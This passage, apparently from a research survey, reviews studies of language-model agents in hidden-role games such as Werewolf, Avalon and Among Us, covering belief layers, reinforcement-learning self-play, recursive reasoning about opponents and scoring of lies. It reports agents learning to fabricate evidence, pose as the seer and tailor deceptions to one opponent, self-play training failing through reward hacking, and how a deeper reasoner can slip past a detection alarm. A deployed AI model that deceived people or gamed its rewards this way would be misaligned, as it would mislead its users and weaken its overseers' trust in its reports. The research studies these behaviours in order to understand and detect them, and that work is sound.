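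Gao and colleagues do not establish why the werewolves did worse. They point out that a werewolf has little use for estimates of who the werewolves are, and suggest that a future version should estimate who the seer, witch and hunter are. The werewolves' limited use for the estimates would explain why they did not improve, but not why they did worse.

Gao and colleagues also suggest that the belief section may change how agents behave, whatever it contains. An agent that reads a list of suspects may start to play like a detector. When only the werewolves had the layer, the top suspect on their lists was a werewolf 90% of the time, so the lists mostly named their own partners. A model that keeps reading this might discuss its partners too much or defend them too obviously. This is speculation, and checking it would require reading the werewolves' speeches closely. Gao and colleagues leave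 annotated studies of single games to future work.

They also suggest that the two sides' layers interact unevenly. But the werewolves did 10.8 points worse with the layer against opponents without one and 13.7 points worse against opponents with one, a difference well within the noise. The harm to the werewolves apparently did not depend much on whether the good side had the layer too.

Technical failures are a less likely cause. If the model fails to answer, the program substitutes a safe action, which can hurt one side more than the other. A witch who skips a turn loses a chance to act, while a werewolf's partners can still choose a victim. But the model returned no errors in any of the eight batches, and in the 200 games with the layer on both sides, the program substituted an action in 28 of 11,724 decisions.

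A rerun raises doubts about the size of the effect. To test the system under heavy load, Gao and colleagues repeated the condition with the layer on both sides, using a concurrency setting of 32 instead of 4. The good side won 30.0% of those 100 games, plus or minus 9 points. They correctly describe this as within the broad range of the other batches, but using this result would cut the net change from 18.5 points to 9.5. The gap between 30.0% and the original batch's 39.0% could be chance. If the load made no difference, the two batches together give the good side 108 wins in 300 games (36.0%) and a net change of 15.5 points.

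The good side won 33.3% of 120 games with a version of the layer that adds to probabilities directly instead of to their logits. The net change therefore looks reliable in direction, but not in size, for this model and these prompts.

### Whether agents followed their beliefs

When both sides had the layer, agents chose their top suspect in only 21% of the relevant decisions. Gao and colleagues see this as a reason to doubt that the content of the beliefs caused the improvement. But the figure combines both sides, and a werewolf whose top suspect is a partner has good reason to choose someone else. The rate was 37% when only the good side had the layer and 9% when only the werewolves had it.

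Even 37% is hard to interpret. An agent picking at random among the eight other players would match the top suspect about 13% of the time, but an agent and its layer follow the same game and could arrive at the same suspect independently. The natural comparison is with agents that never see their layer. The system can hide the layer from agents, but Gao and colleagues do not report how often those agents' actions matched it.

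A low match matters less here because the advice was poor. Across both sides, the top suspect was a werewolf 69% of the time, but the werewolves' knowledge of their partners inflates that figure. When only the good side had the layer, the top suspect was a werewolf 49% of the time, compared with about 37.5% for a random guess. On average, these agents' layers gave werewolves a probability only 4 percentage points higher than they gave innocent players. A small gain for the good side is about what one would expect from advice this weak.

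Gao and colleagues tried to make agents follow the layer more closely. In 80 games, the prompt encouraged agents to follow the layer when its confidence was high, and in another 80 it insisted more strongly. Agents' match with the layer rose only from 25% to 28%, and the good side's win rate fell from 41.2% to 36.2%, a difference well within the margin of error. They suggest that the beliefs were often too evenly spread to give a clear recommendation, and that forcing an agent to act on them would turn uncertainty into false confidence.

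This explanation fits the weak beliefs on the good side. But the stronger prompt barely changed what agents did, so the test mainly shows that this wording did not make them obey. It gives little evidence about how they would have fared if they had.

### Fewer wrong poisonings

The witch's use of poison shows behavior more directly, because poisoning a good player helps the werewolves.

| | Layer on neither side | Layer on both sides |
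|---|---|---|
| Games | 200 | 200 |
| Poisonings | 29 | 11 |
| Good players poisoned | 22 (76%) | 4 (36%) |
| Werewolves poisoned | 7 | 7 |

Without the layer, the witch chose whom to poison no better than chance. Five of the eight other players are good at the start, so a random choice would poison a good player about 63% of the time. With the layer, the witch poisoned the same number of werewolves but far fewer good players. The difference in accuracy is statistically significant (p = 0.03), though it is based on only 40 poisonings.

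The layer may have helped by making the witch more cautious. An agent that sees several players with similar probabilities has a reason to wait, even if the list never identifies the right target. Comparing actions with top suspects would not detect this caution, so the 21% could understate how many decisions the layer influenced.

Fewer wrong poisonings cannot explain the whole result. The good side won 37 more games with the layer on both sides than with it on neither. Wrong poisonings fell by 18, which would explain only about half of that gain even if each one had lost the good side a game. The poison counts cover only these two conditions. If the witch's own beliefs made the difference, the improvement should appear when only the good side has the layer. If it appears when only the werewolves have it, their play must have made them easier to spot or made innocent players look less suspicious.

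### The baseline prompt

Gao and colleagues gave the agents without a belief layer the prompt designed for the layer, with the beliefs removed. Instructions that refer to missing information could confuse an agent, so these agents may have played worse than they would have with an ordinary Werewolf prompt. Part of the good side's gain from the belief layer may therefore come from removing that confusion.

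The flaw does not easily explain the werewolves' losses. Werewolves without the layer had the same incomplete prompt, so if the gap was harmful, filling it should have helped them, but they did worse.

Gao and colleagues propose two further controls: a prompt that never had a belief section, and one with the usual section but shuffled beliefs. They also want to repeat the tests on a second model. Giving the shuffled beliefs only to the werewolves would be especially informative. If the good side still won about 31% of games, the presence of the section would be enough to explain the werewolves' losses. If its win rate fell back to about 20%, the section's content would have to be responsible. Reliably distinguishing these two results would take about 250 games per condition.

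## Training through self-play and memory across games

ReCon and the belief layer guide an agent's reasoning without changing its language model, whereas reinforcement learning updates the model itself. The agent plays many games, and each update makes the choices that led to high rewards more likely. In self-play, the opponents are copies or earlier versions of the agent, so they improve too and, unlike a fixed opponent, can learn to counter the agent's habits.

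Winning is a poor measure of whether any single vote or remark was good, even though it is the obvious thing to reward. A crewmate in Among Us can vote for the impostor and still lose because the others did not, or vote for an innocent player and still win.

### Rewards for listening and speaking

Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, added rewards based on players' beliefs. They used a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters and a text version of Among Us with four crewmates and one impostor. Each survivor speaks twice before a vote. Before the discussion and between messages, the program prompts every living crewmate to say whom it would vote for. These answers don't affect the game, but they show how each message changes beliefs.

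Write π(q | τ) for the probability that a crewmate would vote for the true impostor q, given everything τ that it has seen and heard. The listening objective is to minimize

L = −log π(q | τ).

If the crewmate gives the impostor a probability of 1/3, the loss is 1.10. At 0.8, it is 0.22.

For speaking, B is the sum of these probabilities over all living crewmates, and a speaker's reward is the change that its message produces:

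r = B(after) − B(before).

Suppose three crewmates are alive and each assigns a probability of 1/3 to the true impostor being the impostor, so B, the sum of these probabilities, is 1. If a message changes the probabilities to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, B rises to 1.5 and the speaker receives a reward of 0.5. The training program computes B using the impostor's identity, which the speaker may not know.

The speaking reward depends on what listeners believe after hearing a message, whether or not the message is true. Sarkar and colleagues found that crewmates often made up evidence to get the real impostor voted out. Such a lie would not count as deceptive under the belief misalignment measure, because it moves beliefs about the impostor closer to the truth.

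In the first stage, only crewmates learned. The impostor and one crewmate were frozen copies of a model trained only to listen, so the impostor could not adapt. Untrained models won less than 20% of games. Crewmates trained only to win did better but still voted almost at random. Even those that started from the listening model soon lost the ability to identify the impostor. Crewmates trained on all three objectives won twice as often as those trained only to win.

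Most of that improvement came from training the model to listen, and the speaking reward added relatively little. The model already tended to share its suspicions, so crewmates who understood the evidence better also had more useful things to say.

### Impostors that adapt

Crewmates trained against a fixed impostor can learn tricks that only work on that impostor. When all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes stayed silent so that only the impostor spoke, then voted it out. This won almost every game but would fail against an impostor who knew the trick. Sarkar and colleagues kept one crewmate's weights fixed during training to prevent such conventions.

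They then trained impostors with the same win reward and the opposite speaking reward. An impostor who sent the message in the example above would lose 0.5 instead of gaining it. The two sides took turns learning, each against earlier versions of the other. Within a few rounds, the crewmates' win rate settled at 51% to 56%, depending on the training run.

The impostors learned to accuse their accusers and to imitate how crewmates talked. Crewmates who had not seen the murder tended to support other players' claims, which sometimes helped the impostor. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that the crewmates' strategy is robust. That is fair for the impostors this training produced, but it may not hold against better liars, because the impostors were small models limited to about a sentence per message. Crewmates can also win by finishing their tasks, so a win rate near 50% doesn't mean that lying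 and detection were equally strong.

### Reading other players and influencing them

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, trained similar skills in larger models. They call these skills social reading (inferring hidden roles and predicting decisions) and social influence (changing how others vote). They first trained one player at a time, in various roles, against fixed models and rewarded only wins. The results fluctuated widely, and the trained player won only about 25% of its Avalon games on average.

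The Assassin, an evil role, was an exception. Its reward depends heavily on recognizing Merlin, and it got steadily better at doing so. It also learned to say very little during the game and concentrate on the final guess.

Directly rewarding models for inferring other players' roles or sides worked more reliably than training them to influence others. One model's accuracy rose from 55% to 78% at identifying players' sides in Avalon and from 46% to 65% at finding werewolves. To train influence, Zhang and colleagues had models play the Minion, an ally who knows the werewolf's identity and tries to steer votes onto another player. Success improved by only 2% to 6% in three of the five models, and by 12% and 29% in the other two.

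They conclude that reading other players is easier to train than influencing them. The evidence comes mainly from the Minion role, because training agents to sway team votes in Avalon did improve all five models, by 11% to 21%. The result also doesn't show that detectors benefit more than deceivers, since both sides need both skills.

Zhang and colleagues also had one model control all the good players in nine-player Werewolf and rewarded it for reading and influencing other players, but not for winning. Its win rate rose from about 10% to at least 95% during training. Against nine different models playing the werewolves, it won between 72% and 96% of games. None of these opponents could adapt, and there is no matching test of trained werewolves.

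Prompting had a much smaller effect. Instructions to use both skills raised the good side's win rate in Werewolf by 3 to 13 percentage points, depending on the model. Persuasive players who suspect the wrong person can do their own side considerable harm. For one model, instructions about influence alone lowered the win rate from 21% to 12%, while instructions about both skills raised it to 34%.

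### Learning what to say in Werewolf

Earlier studies left the wording to an existing language model and trained a separate policy to choose what to say. *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses a seven-player game with two werewolves, a seer, a doctor and three villagers. The language model rates each player's reliability, guesses their roles and proposes several different actions. A small trained network then picks one of those actions.

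The network corrects habits that opponents could exploit. GPT-4 correctly explained that one should play rock-paper-scissors at random, but then chose rock too often. In Werewolf, the doctor's safest choice on the first night is to protect itself, because anyone else might be a werewolf. A prompted agent protected someone else 38% of the time, while the trained agent protected itself 94% of the time.

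Xu and colleagues trained the network to play both sides. It played against current and past versions of itself, which improved during training, and against agents with fixed styles of play. The table shows win rates against the finished agent, which was no longer learning.

| Version | As the good side | As the werewolves |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 30% | 70% |
| Language model picks the action | 23% | 61% |
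| Language model proposes only one action | 22% | 61% |
| Also without guessing roles | 16% | 54% |

Each component helped both sides by similar amounts. The trained choice added 7 percentage points to the good side's win rate and 9 to the werewolves', while guessing roles added 6 and 7, respectively. The good side's 30% win rate is well above the roughly 8% expected if players voted at random and had no special powers, since they would have to vote out a werewolf in both of the first two votes (1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12).

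In games with six people, the agent won 36% of the time as a good player and 67% as a werewolf, compared with 38% and 66% for a seventh person in its place. The six people knew which player was the agent.

In *Learning to Discuss Strategically*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a policy for One Night Ultimate Werewolf to choose among six tactics: giving evidence, accusing or defending, each honestly or deceptively. In this game, some roles can swap players' cards during the night, which can change the side a player is on.

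They analyzed a game with two werewolves and a Robber, who may swap cards with one of them. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Let α be the probability that the werewolves give to the Robber not having swapped. In the equilibria that Jin and colleagues derive, α is at most 1/2 and the Robber's expected payoff is

1 + 1/(2α) − 1/(4α²).

The payoff is 0.25 at α = 1/3 and reaches its maximum of 1 at α = 1/2. The formula does not include what the Robber actually did, so only the others' beliefs about it matter. In this small game, however, the Robber's best payoff from talking only equals the 1 it gets when nobody may talk.

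Jin and colleagues trained one policy for every role from records of games played by GPT-4, so no opponent could adapt during training. They then tested it in one seat of a five-player game, in sets of 30 games. Against agents running on Gemini, the policy won 70% of games, compared with 62% when the language model chose the tactic and 40% without tactics, so most of the gain over playing without tactics came from having a list to choose from. Against GPT-4 agents, the corresponding figures were 50%, 37% and 32%. When a whole side used the policy, the village gained more than the werewolves, possibly because the rules already favored the werewolves.

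In *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025) replaced that hand-written list of tactics with categories found by a program, and they also trained the language model.

1. The model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, plays every role against itself and proposes several statements at each turn.
2. A program groups the statements by meaning. One group might contain false claims to be the seer.
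3. Counterfactual regret minimization, the method DeepRole used, works out how often each role should use each kind of statement.
4. Further training teaches the language model to prefer the statements that this strategy favors, and the process begins again.

Each side therefore learned against an opponent that was also learning. Early in training, werewolves sometimes revealed their own role. Later they posed as the seer and reported invented results, while the real seer learned to ask all the villagers to vote for the same suspect.

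Xu and colleagues tested the model after each round of training against the final version, which no longer changed.

| Training rounds | Good side identifies werewolves | Good side wins | Werewolves identify seer | Werewolves win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 18% | 61% | 54% |
| 2 | 66% | 23% | 68% | 63% |
| 3 | 72% | 27% | 73% | 73% |

The werewolves gained 19 percentage points between the first and third rounds, and the good side gained 9. But each result comes from 100 games, so chance could explain the difference between those gains.

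In another test from the same study, the first-round model won 30% of games as the good side and 70% as the werewolves. These figures add up to 100%, as they would if the model had played copies of itself. If it did, this test completes the two-by-two comparison, and the good side won 30% of games when neither side had the two extra rounds of training and 27% when both did. The extra training would then have made both sides stronger without clearly changing the balance between them.

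ReCon did about as poorly as ReAct, which has no special steps for reasoning about beliefs. Against the final model, ReCon won 16% of games as the good side and 60% as the werewolves, while ReAct won 16% and 58%. Xu and colleagues had to adapt ReCon's Avalon prompts to Werewolf, which may have weakened it.

### Deception that fits one opponent

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's gains on each side of a hidden-role game carried over to an unfamiliar opponent. They first trained Qwen3-4B to imitate winning players, then rewarded it only for wins in three hidden-role games, including Werewolf. The model trained on both sides, playing one seat at a time with frozen teammates against a fixed opponent, Gemma-3-27B. In the tests, it controlled a whole team in those three games and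 three new ones. The table shows its win rates before and after the reinforcement learning, each based on 360 games.

| Side | Against Gemma-3-27B | Against Qwen3.8-27B, not used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Good side | 44.4% → 61.1% | 40.8% → 57.2% |
| Evil side | 51.9% → 74.4% | 37.5% → 37.5% |

The good side improved by about 16 percentage points against either opponent. The evil side improved by 22.5 points against the opponent it had trained with but did not improve against the new one. With this many games, a true gain of more than about 7 points for the evil side against the new opponent is unlikely. He and colleagues suggest that the model learned deceptions suited to Gemma. These results are the clearest evidence so far of a difference between the two sides, although they come from one training run and one new opponent.

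The trained deceivers told fewer outright lies. Claims they knew to be false fell from 13% to 8% of their statements, while accusations against players they knew to be innocent rose from 22% to 34%. The other players can't easily disprove these accusations from the game record.

The good side improved partly because its players worked together better. In 37 of 60 Werewolf games, up from 15, all the villagers voted for a werewolf on the first day, and they won 36 of those 37. In one game, the seer named two suspects and said they were targeting a player called Shirley. The other three villagers, including Shirley, repeated most of the speech word for word.

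This may explain why the good side's gains carried over. At test time, the same model controlled every good player, so its habits of cooperation worked regardless of which model played the werewolves. A werewolf, by contrast, has to fool players controlled by a different model. But a werewolf that learned to pose as the seer could exploit villagers who repeat whatever they hear, and neither opponent in these tests could learn to do this.

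Training against an opponent that adapts is harder to keep stable. When He and colleagues had one model learn both sides through self-play, it improved for about 40 updates but collapsed near the 90th, generating text until it reached the length limit. *One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also describes self-play, with one model playing every role in Werewolf. Unless the model started from good examples, such as expert human games, training easily failed through reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without playing well. Werewolf makes this problem worse because one side always wins, even if both play badly.

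### Memory between Avalon games

Agents can also learn from earlier games without any change to the model. Ellawela had GPT-5.1 agents play series of Avalon games and keep notes. After each game, the program revealed everyone's role, and each agent assessed its own play and commented on the others. Each agent began the next game with its last three self-assessments and all its earlier comments on every player. Agents on both sides had these notes, so all the players could adapt to one another.

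Over 50 games with the same five players, the agents formed reputations that depended on role. They called Bob "straightforward" 27 times after games in which he was good and never after games in which he was evil. They called him "subtle" 16 times after games in which he was evil and 12 times after games in which he was good.

In principle, such patterns can help a good player identify an evil one. Bob should be evil in about 20 of the 50 games. With four other players commenting each time, "subtle" appeared in about 20% of comments on an evil Bob and 10% of those on a good Bob. A good player who thinks Bob has a 50% chance of being evil should raise that to 67% after noticing subtle play. This clue is probably weaker than that, because the agents wrote their comments after learning Bob's role and may have read subtlety into ordinary play.

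The agents also used reputation to decide whom to trust, which was less reasonable because the program dealt the roles at random each game, so a good reputation was no evidence that a player was currently on the good side. After 20 games, Ellawela compared the two players who had received the most positive comments with the two who had received the fewest. Over the next 30 games, the favored pair got 150 places on approved teams and the other pair got 103. With only four players in the comparison, the difference could also reflect which roles they happened to receive. By game 35, one of the agents, Bob, was warning that relying on past games "can be a trap" if a trusted player was now evil.

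An evil player with a good reputation might find it easier to join missions. Evil players built trust first more often at higher reasoning effort, but Ellawela did not report how often they did so with and without memory, so the study doesn't show that memory led them to do it.

The win rates are weak evidence that memory helps the good side. Across tables of five to ten players, the evil side won 40 of 60 games with memory and 48 of 60 without. A gap this large would occur by chance more than 10% of the time, and half of the gap comes from the nine-player games. In the five-player games, the evil side won six out of ten both with and without memory.

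## Whether deeper reasoning about opponents favors the deceiver

In self-play, each side improves by learning what the other expects. In theory, the player who reasons one level deeper than the opponent has the advantage, whether that player is the liar or the listener.

### Levels of recursion

Suppose that players in a game of Werewolf may announce that they are the seer.

- A level-0 villager takes claims at face value and votes with whoever claims to be the seer.
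- A level-1 werewolf expects this, falsely claims to be the seer and accuses a villager.
- A level-2 villager expects such a werewolf and votes against the first player who makes the claim.
- A level-3 werewolf expects that, says nothing, and lets the villager turn on the real seer.

A player who reasons one level deeper than an opponent beats that opponent, but reasoning deeper than that can backfire. For example, a level-3 werewolf stays silent, which lets level-0 villagers follow the real seer.

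Levels of reasoning differ from orders of belief. The level-1 werewolf already needs a second-order belief, because it predicts what villagers will believe about it. ReCon reasons at about this level when it imagines its listeners.

### Why a deeper player can manipulate a shallower one

In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) argue that a player limited to a certain number of levels of reasoning has no direct defense against a deeper one. In their framework, a level-2 player can imagine only level-1 opponents, and a level-1 player only level-0 opponents. Bayes' rule only moves probability among the opponents a player can imagine, so no amount of evidence will lead the player to identify a deeper one. The player also cannot simply add the deeper opponent to the ones it considers, because that opponent's mind contains a complete model of the player, who would have to reason about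 itself from outside.

One of their two test games has 12 rounds and no talking. Chance picks one of two payoff tables, and only the row player may learn which. In each round, both players choose at the same time, and the table shows how much the row player wins from the column player.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
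| Game 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose the true game is Game 1. A simple row player, who gives no thought to the opponent's reasoning, assumes each column is equally likely. It plays top because that row averages 2 points, while the bottom row averages 2/3. In Game 2 it would play bottom, so a level-0 column player takes "top" as a sign of Game 1 and safely picks the middle column.

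A level-1 row player exploits this by opening with the bottom row. The column player concludes that they are in Game 2, picks the left column and loses 4 points. In the simulations, the deceiver finished 7 points ahead on average, apparently per round, since one successful trick creates a gap of 8. Deeper reasoning also helped the detector. A level-2 column player reads "bottom" as a sign of Game 1, picks the right column and wins 2 points from the deceiver.

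The link between depth and deception is partly a matter of definition. Alon and colleagues count behavior as deception only if it pays at least as well as honesty, creates a false belief, makes the victim act against its own interest, and comes from someone who reasons more deeply than the victim. The last condition excludes deception between players who reason equally deeply, which is common in hidden-role games. A villager may understand that werewolves claim to be the seer half the time and still not know whether this claim is false.

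### Noticing deception without understanding it

A shallow player can still notice that an opponent fits none of the types it knows. Alon and colleagues based a remedy on this idea and tested it mainly in a 12-round ultimatum game. In each round, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share. If the receiver refuses, neither gets anything.

The level-0 receiver knows of two kinds of sender. Bargaining senders start with a low offer and raise it after each refusal, up to a limit, so the receiver can gain by refusing. Random senders make offers that refusing cannot change, so the receiver does best to accept everything. The level-1 sender pretends to be random. It opens with a high offer, which a bargaining sender would hardly ever make, and then offers very little. The receiver keeps accepting, because a random sender is as likely to produce this sequence as any other.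 The level-1 sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected.

The remedy adds an alarm to the receiver's ordinary reasoning.

1. For each type of opponent it knows, the receiver simulates 200 sequences of behavior.
2. It checks whether the real sequence is typical of that type. A file-compression program shrinks repetitive sequences more than varied ones, so a "random" sender who keeps repeating an offer stands out.
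3. It checks whether its total earnings fall within the range that this type of opponent would produce.
4. If either check fails, it rules out that type for good.
5. Once it has ruled out every type, it stops relying on its beliefs about the opponent and switches to a defensive policy. In the ultimatum game, it refuses all further offers.

The second check, on earnings, set off most of the alarms. It detects improbably low totals, which Bayes' rule misses. A random sender offers a total of about 6 units over 12 rounds, give or take 1.1. Twelve offers of 0.1 are as likely as any other exact sequence, but they total only 1.2, which a random sender would almost never offer.

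The deeper sender can predict the alarm, so the alarm also works as a threat. In the simulations, deeper senders still posed as random ones but had to vary their offers and pay more. With one pair of settings, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. Against a sender willing to keep as little as 10%, the best settings raised the receiver's average earnings from 0.1 to 0.2 per round, although some settings cut them by more than half. Against a sender who insisted on keeping at least half, only the most lenient settings left the receiver better off. With the others, the receiver reduced its own earnings by punishing the sender.

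False alarms were the main weakness. Even the most lenient alarm went off in somewhat less than half of the games with a truly random sender, and it lowered the receiver's average from 0.5 to about 0.4. The strictest went off almost every time. Alon and colleagues call the mechanism overly aggressive and compare its mistakes to paranoia. They also point out that a good enough imitation of a random sender would never set it off.

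In the row-and-column game, the player with the alarm was the level-1 row player, the would-be deceiver whom the level-2 column player was exploiting. Its defensive policy was to choose the row whose worst outcome was least bad, which in Game 1 is the top row, the honest choice. Both players then scored zero. This test does not show how well the alarm would protect the naive column player, who has no equally good safe option. That player does not know which game it is in, and if it always picks the right-hand column, it still risks losing 2 points a round.

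### What a suspicious villager can do

A detector in a hidden-role game could run a similar check on its own record. Suppose a villager helps to vote out three players, thinking each was 70% likely to be a werewolf, and all three turn out to be innocent. If its probabilities were sound and the cases independent, this would happen only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). The villager can conclude that something is wrong with its beliefs, even if it doesn't know who misled it or whether it is just a poor judge.

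The harder problem is how to respond. The threat of refusing to cooperate works in the ultimatum game because refusal hurts both players, but in Avalon a good side that rejects every team loses. Song, Sarkadi and Han (2026), in *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception*, draw the same distinction from earlier simulations, which suggest that deterrence can work on deceivers who care only about their own payoff, but probably not on those who want to do better than others, even at a cost to themselves. In a hidden-role game, these two motives are the same, because one side wins only if the other loses.

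The remaining option is safe play, and the good side's closest equivalent in Mafia is the random vote that Braverman and colleagues analyzed. Liars cannot influence a random vote, but a majority has to agree to it, so a suspicious villager cannot adopt it alone.

### The arms race and its limits

If each level of reasoning beats the one below, competition should push both sides to reason more deeply. *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (Sarkadi, 2023) simulated societies of deceivers and investigators who had different levels of theory of mind and could learn from one another. Investigators had to be one level deeper than deceivers to dominate them, which led to a cycle in which each side had reason to overtake the other. Because matching the deceivers' level was not enough, this result is the closest the theory comes to a built-in advantage for deceivers.

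In *Emergent Deception and Skepticism via Theory of Mind*, Schulz, Alon and colleagues simulated a market in which a buyer's choices revealed its preferences to a seller. Buyers who reasoned about the seller learned to make choices that revealed less, and sellers who expected this became skeptical of the choices they saw. Both buyers and sellers developed these strategies with reward as their only goal.

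Song and colleagues leave out levels and study a simpler cycle among deceivers, truth-tellers who never check anything, and investigators who tell the truth and pay to check others. Write c for the cost of deceiving. With their standard values, and no extra penalty for exposure, the first player's advantage in each pairing is

deceiver against truth-teller: 0.5 − c

deceiver against investigator: 0.25 − c

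truth-teller against investigator: 0.25.

If deceiving lowers an agent's payoff by between 0.25 and 0.5, each strategy beats one of the others and loses to the third, as in rock-paper-scissors. Agents copy more successful neighbors, so the population keeps cycling among the three strategies. If deceiving lowers the payoff by less than 0.25, deceivers beat both other strategies.

Song and colleagues then fixed the strategy of some of the 900 agents. On a grid where each agent had four neighbors, when 13% of agents always told the truth, 85% of the rest became deceivers, because the truth-tellers were easy to exploit. Honest players who check nothing can therefore help deception spread. When 29% of agents always investigated, 66% of the rest became truth-tellers.

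The finding that penalties for exposure do not stabilize honesty is less convincing, because the penalty as modeled reduces the deceiver's loss from being caught. With a penalty setting e, the deceiver's payoff against an investigator is (1 − e)(0.25 − c). At the paper's cost of c = 0.4, this payoff is −0.15 without a penalty and −0.03 with e = 0.8.

There is also reason to expect the race toward deeper reasoning to stop early. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) models players who can completely deceive anyone at a lower cognitive level. Even so, in almost all games, everyone in a stable population has the lowest level and plays the same efficient action. This result gives villagers little reassurance, however, because no outcome of a hidden-role game suits both sides.

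Simulations in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013) suggest that reasoning more deeply about an opponent soon stops helping. The agents played rock-paper-scissors, two five-action versions of it, and a bidding game. A zero-order agent learns only from the opponent's past moves. A first-order agent also predicts the opponent's move from what it would do in the opponent's place, and each further order adds another such prediction. The agent relies on whichever prediction has been most accurate.

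In rock-paper-scissors, a third-order agent plays the same move as a zero-order agent. Against an opponent who favors rock, a zero-order agent plays paper, a first-order agent expects paper and plays scissors, a second-order agent expects scissors and plays rock, and a third-order agent expects rock and plays paper. The larger games test whether this short cycle explains the limit. In the bidding game, each player has tokens worth 1 to 5 and uses each once, and the higher token wins the round.

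de Weerd and colleagues found the same pattern in all four games. First- and second-order agents clearly beat opponents one order below them. In the bidding game, third-order agents scored close to zero against second-order ones, and a fourth order helped only in special circumstances.

How deep reasoning about opponents can usefully go depends on the game. In de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022), *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*, two agents compete to trade with a third. Third-order reasoning still helped the agent that used it, but fourth-order reasoning added nothing. Theory of mind was worth at most about 2 points when the game never changed. With a new board every game, first-order agents gained 22 points against zero-order competitors, who gained none. Players in hidden-role games get new roles each time, so these games may reward theory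 of mind more than rock-paper-scissors does.

People seem to stop at a similar depth. In *Cooperation, Deception and Theory of Mind in a Cyclic Game*, Top, de Weerd and colleagues let players signal to each other in a game whose actions are arranged in a circle. A player scores by being one step ahead of another. Most players lied, although cooperating would have earned more points, and they usually reasoned no deeper than second order.

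Competition can also make language models lie more often without making their lies more sophisticated. *Evolving Deception* (2026) examines the private reflections of agents that bid against each other and change their strategies over time. When nothing steered them towards deception, Gemini agents decided to lie in 80% of turns and Qwen agents in 60%, but they rarely planned to improve an existing lie. Agents planned such improvements mainly when the process steered them towards deception.

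### A player who wants to look guilty

The Jester in Mittal's version of Werewolf tests whether language models reason beyond level 0. A level-0 villager votes against whoever looks most suspicious, which the Jester exploits because it wins only if the others vote it out. A level-2 villager has to ask why a player looks suspicious and whether that player wants to be voted out, much as AVCORP's Investigator asks what a suspect wants others to believe.

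Each game has six villagers, a doctor, two werewolves and the Jester. Mittal left out the seer, whose reliable checks would make the inference too easy. After a debate, players vote and explain their votes, those accused defend themselves, and everyone votes again. Voting someone out takes votes from more than half of the living players. The Jester loses if the werewolves kill it or it survives to the end. In the prompts, Mittal warned players in every other role not to vote out a player just for looking suspicious, because that player might be the Jester.

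The table shows win rates in the 60 main games, ten for each model with and without lessons from earlier games.

| Model | Jester, no lessons | Jester, lessons | Villagers, no lessons | Villagers, lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 70% | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 | 40% | 60% | 50% | 20% |

With so few games, even DeepSeek's rise from 30% to 70% could be chance (p = 0.18). The same player name was the Jester in every game of a batch, which could have revealed the role. Mittal therefore reran GPT-4.1 with shuffled roles in about 30 games per condition. The Jester won 62.5% of these games without lessons and 93.3% with them, whereas lessons had seemed slightly harmful in the earlier games.

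The Jester's win rate may overstate the villagers' failure at theory of mind, which Mittal takes it to measure directly. Suppose the villagers always identify the three suspicious players but cannot tell the Jester from the two werewolves. Ignoring night kills, they would vote out both werewolves before the Jester in 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 of games, and the Jester would win the other two-thirds. In the shuffled games that Mittal compared with games without a Jester, the villagers won 35% and the Jester 58%. The GPT-4.1 villagers may have been very good at spotting suspicious behavior but unable to tell the Jester from a werewolf. If the Jester imitated a werewolf perfectly, reasoning about its public behavior could not have helped them do so.

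To test whether the public record contained any clues, Mittal had DeepSeek-V3.1 read the transcripts of 54 games and guess each player's role. The model labeled the Jester correctly 25.1% of the time, which Mittal treats as chance because there are four roles. But it labeled 83.5% of villagers correctly, so it labeled at most 16.5% of them as Jesters. It must therefore have detected some difference between Jesters and villagers. Whether it could tell Jesters from werewolves depends on how often it labeled werewolves as Jesters.

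The werewolves know their own partners, so they have less excuse for helping to vote out the Jester, which they did on the first day in 22 of the 60 games across all three models. Mittal also counts as self-sabotage 12 games in which they killed the Jester at night. That seems wrong, because a night kill stops the Jester from winning, although the werewolves also lose a useful decoy.

As a rough measure of how deeply each model reasoned, Mittal counted the lessons that contrast two impressions, such as seeming like a werewolf without seeming like a villager. Such lessons made up 15.4% of DeepSeek's total, 4.8% of GPT-4.1's and none of Llama's. Mittal links this depth to how much each model gained from its lessons. DeepSeek gained the most, but in the main games Llama gained 20 points while GPT-4.1 lost 10. The models rank the same on depth and gains only if GPT-4.1's loss is replaced with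 its 31-point gain from the shuffled games, and three models are too few to establish a link.

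## How well models lie and how well they detect lies

Some language models lie better than others, and some are better at catching liars, even without an added reasoning step. Several recent studies have scored these two skills separately and compared how quickly each improves as models get stronger. Unlike the experiments with ReCon and the belief layer, these studies mostly compare different models. A stronger model also remembers more of the game, follows the rules better and plans its moves better, so these comparisons cannot show how much belief reasoning alone would add.

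Researchers measure lying and lie detection separately by labeling each statement as honest or deceptive and checking whether listeners noticed the deception, by asking players what they believe before and after a discussion, or by giving each model a separate rating for each role.

### Labels on each statement

Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025), in *WOLF*, labeled the public statements in 100 games of Werewolf with two werewolves, four villagers, a seer and a doctor. After each statement, the speaker privately records whether it was deceptive and, if so, whether it was an omission, a distortion, a misdirection or a fabrication. The other players record whether they think it was deceptive and rate their suspicion from 0 to 1. The program then updates each listener's running suspicion of the speaker:

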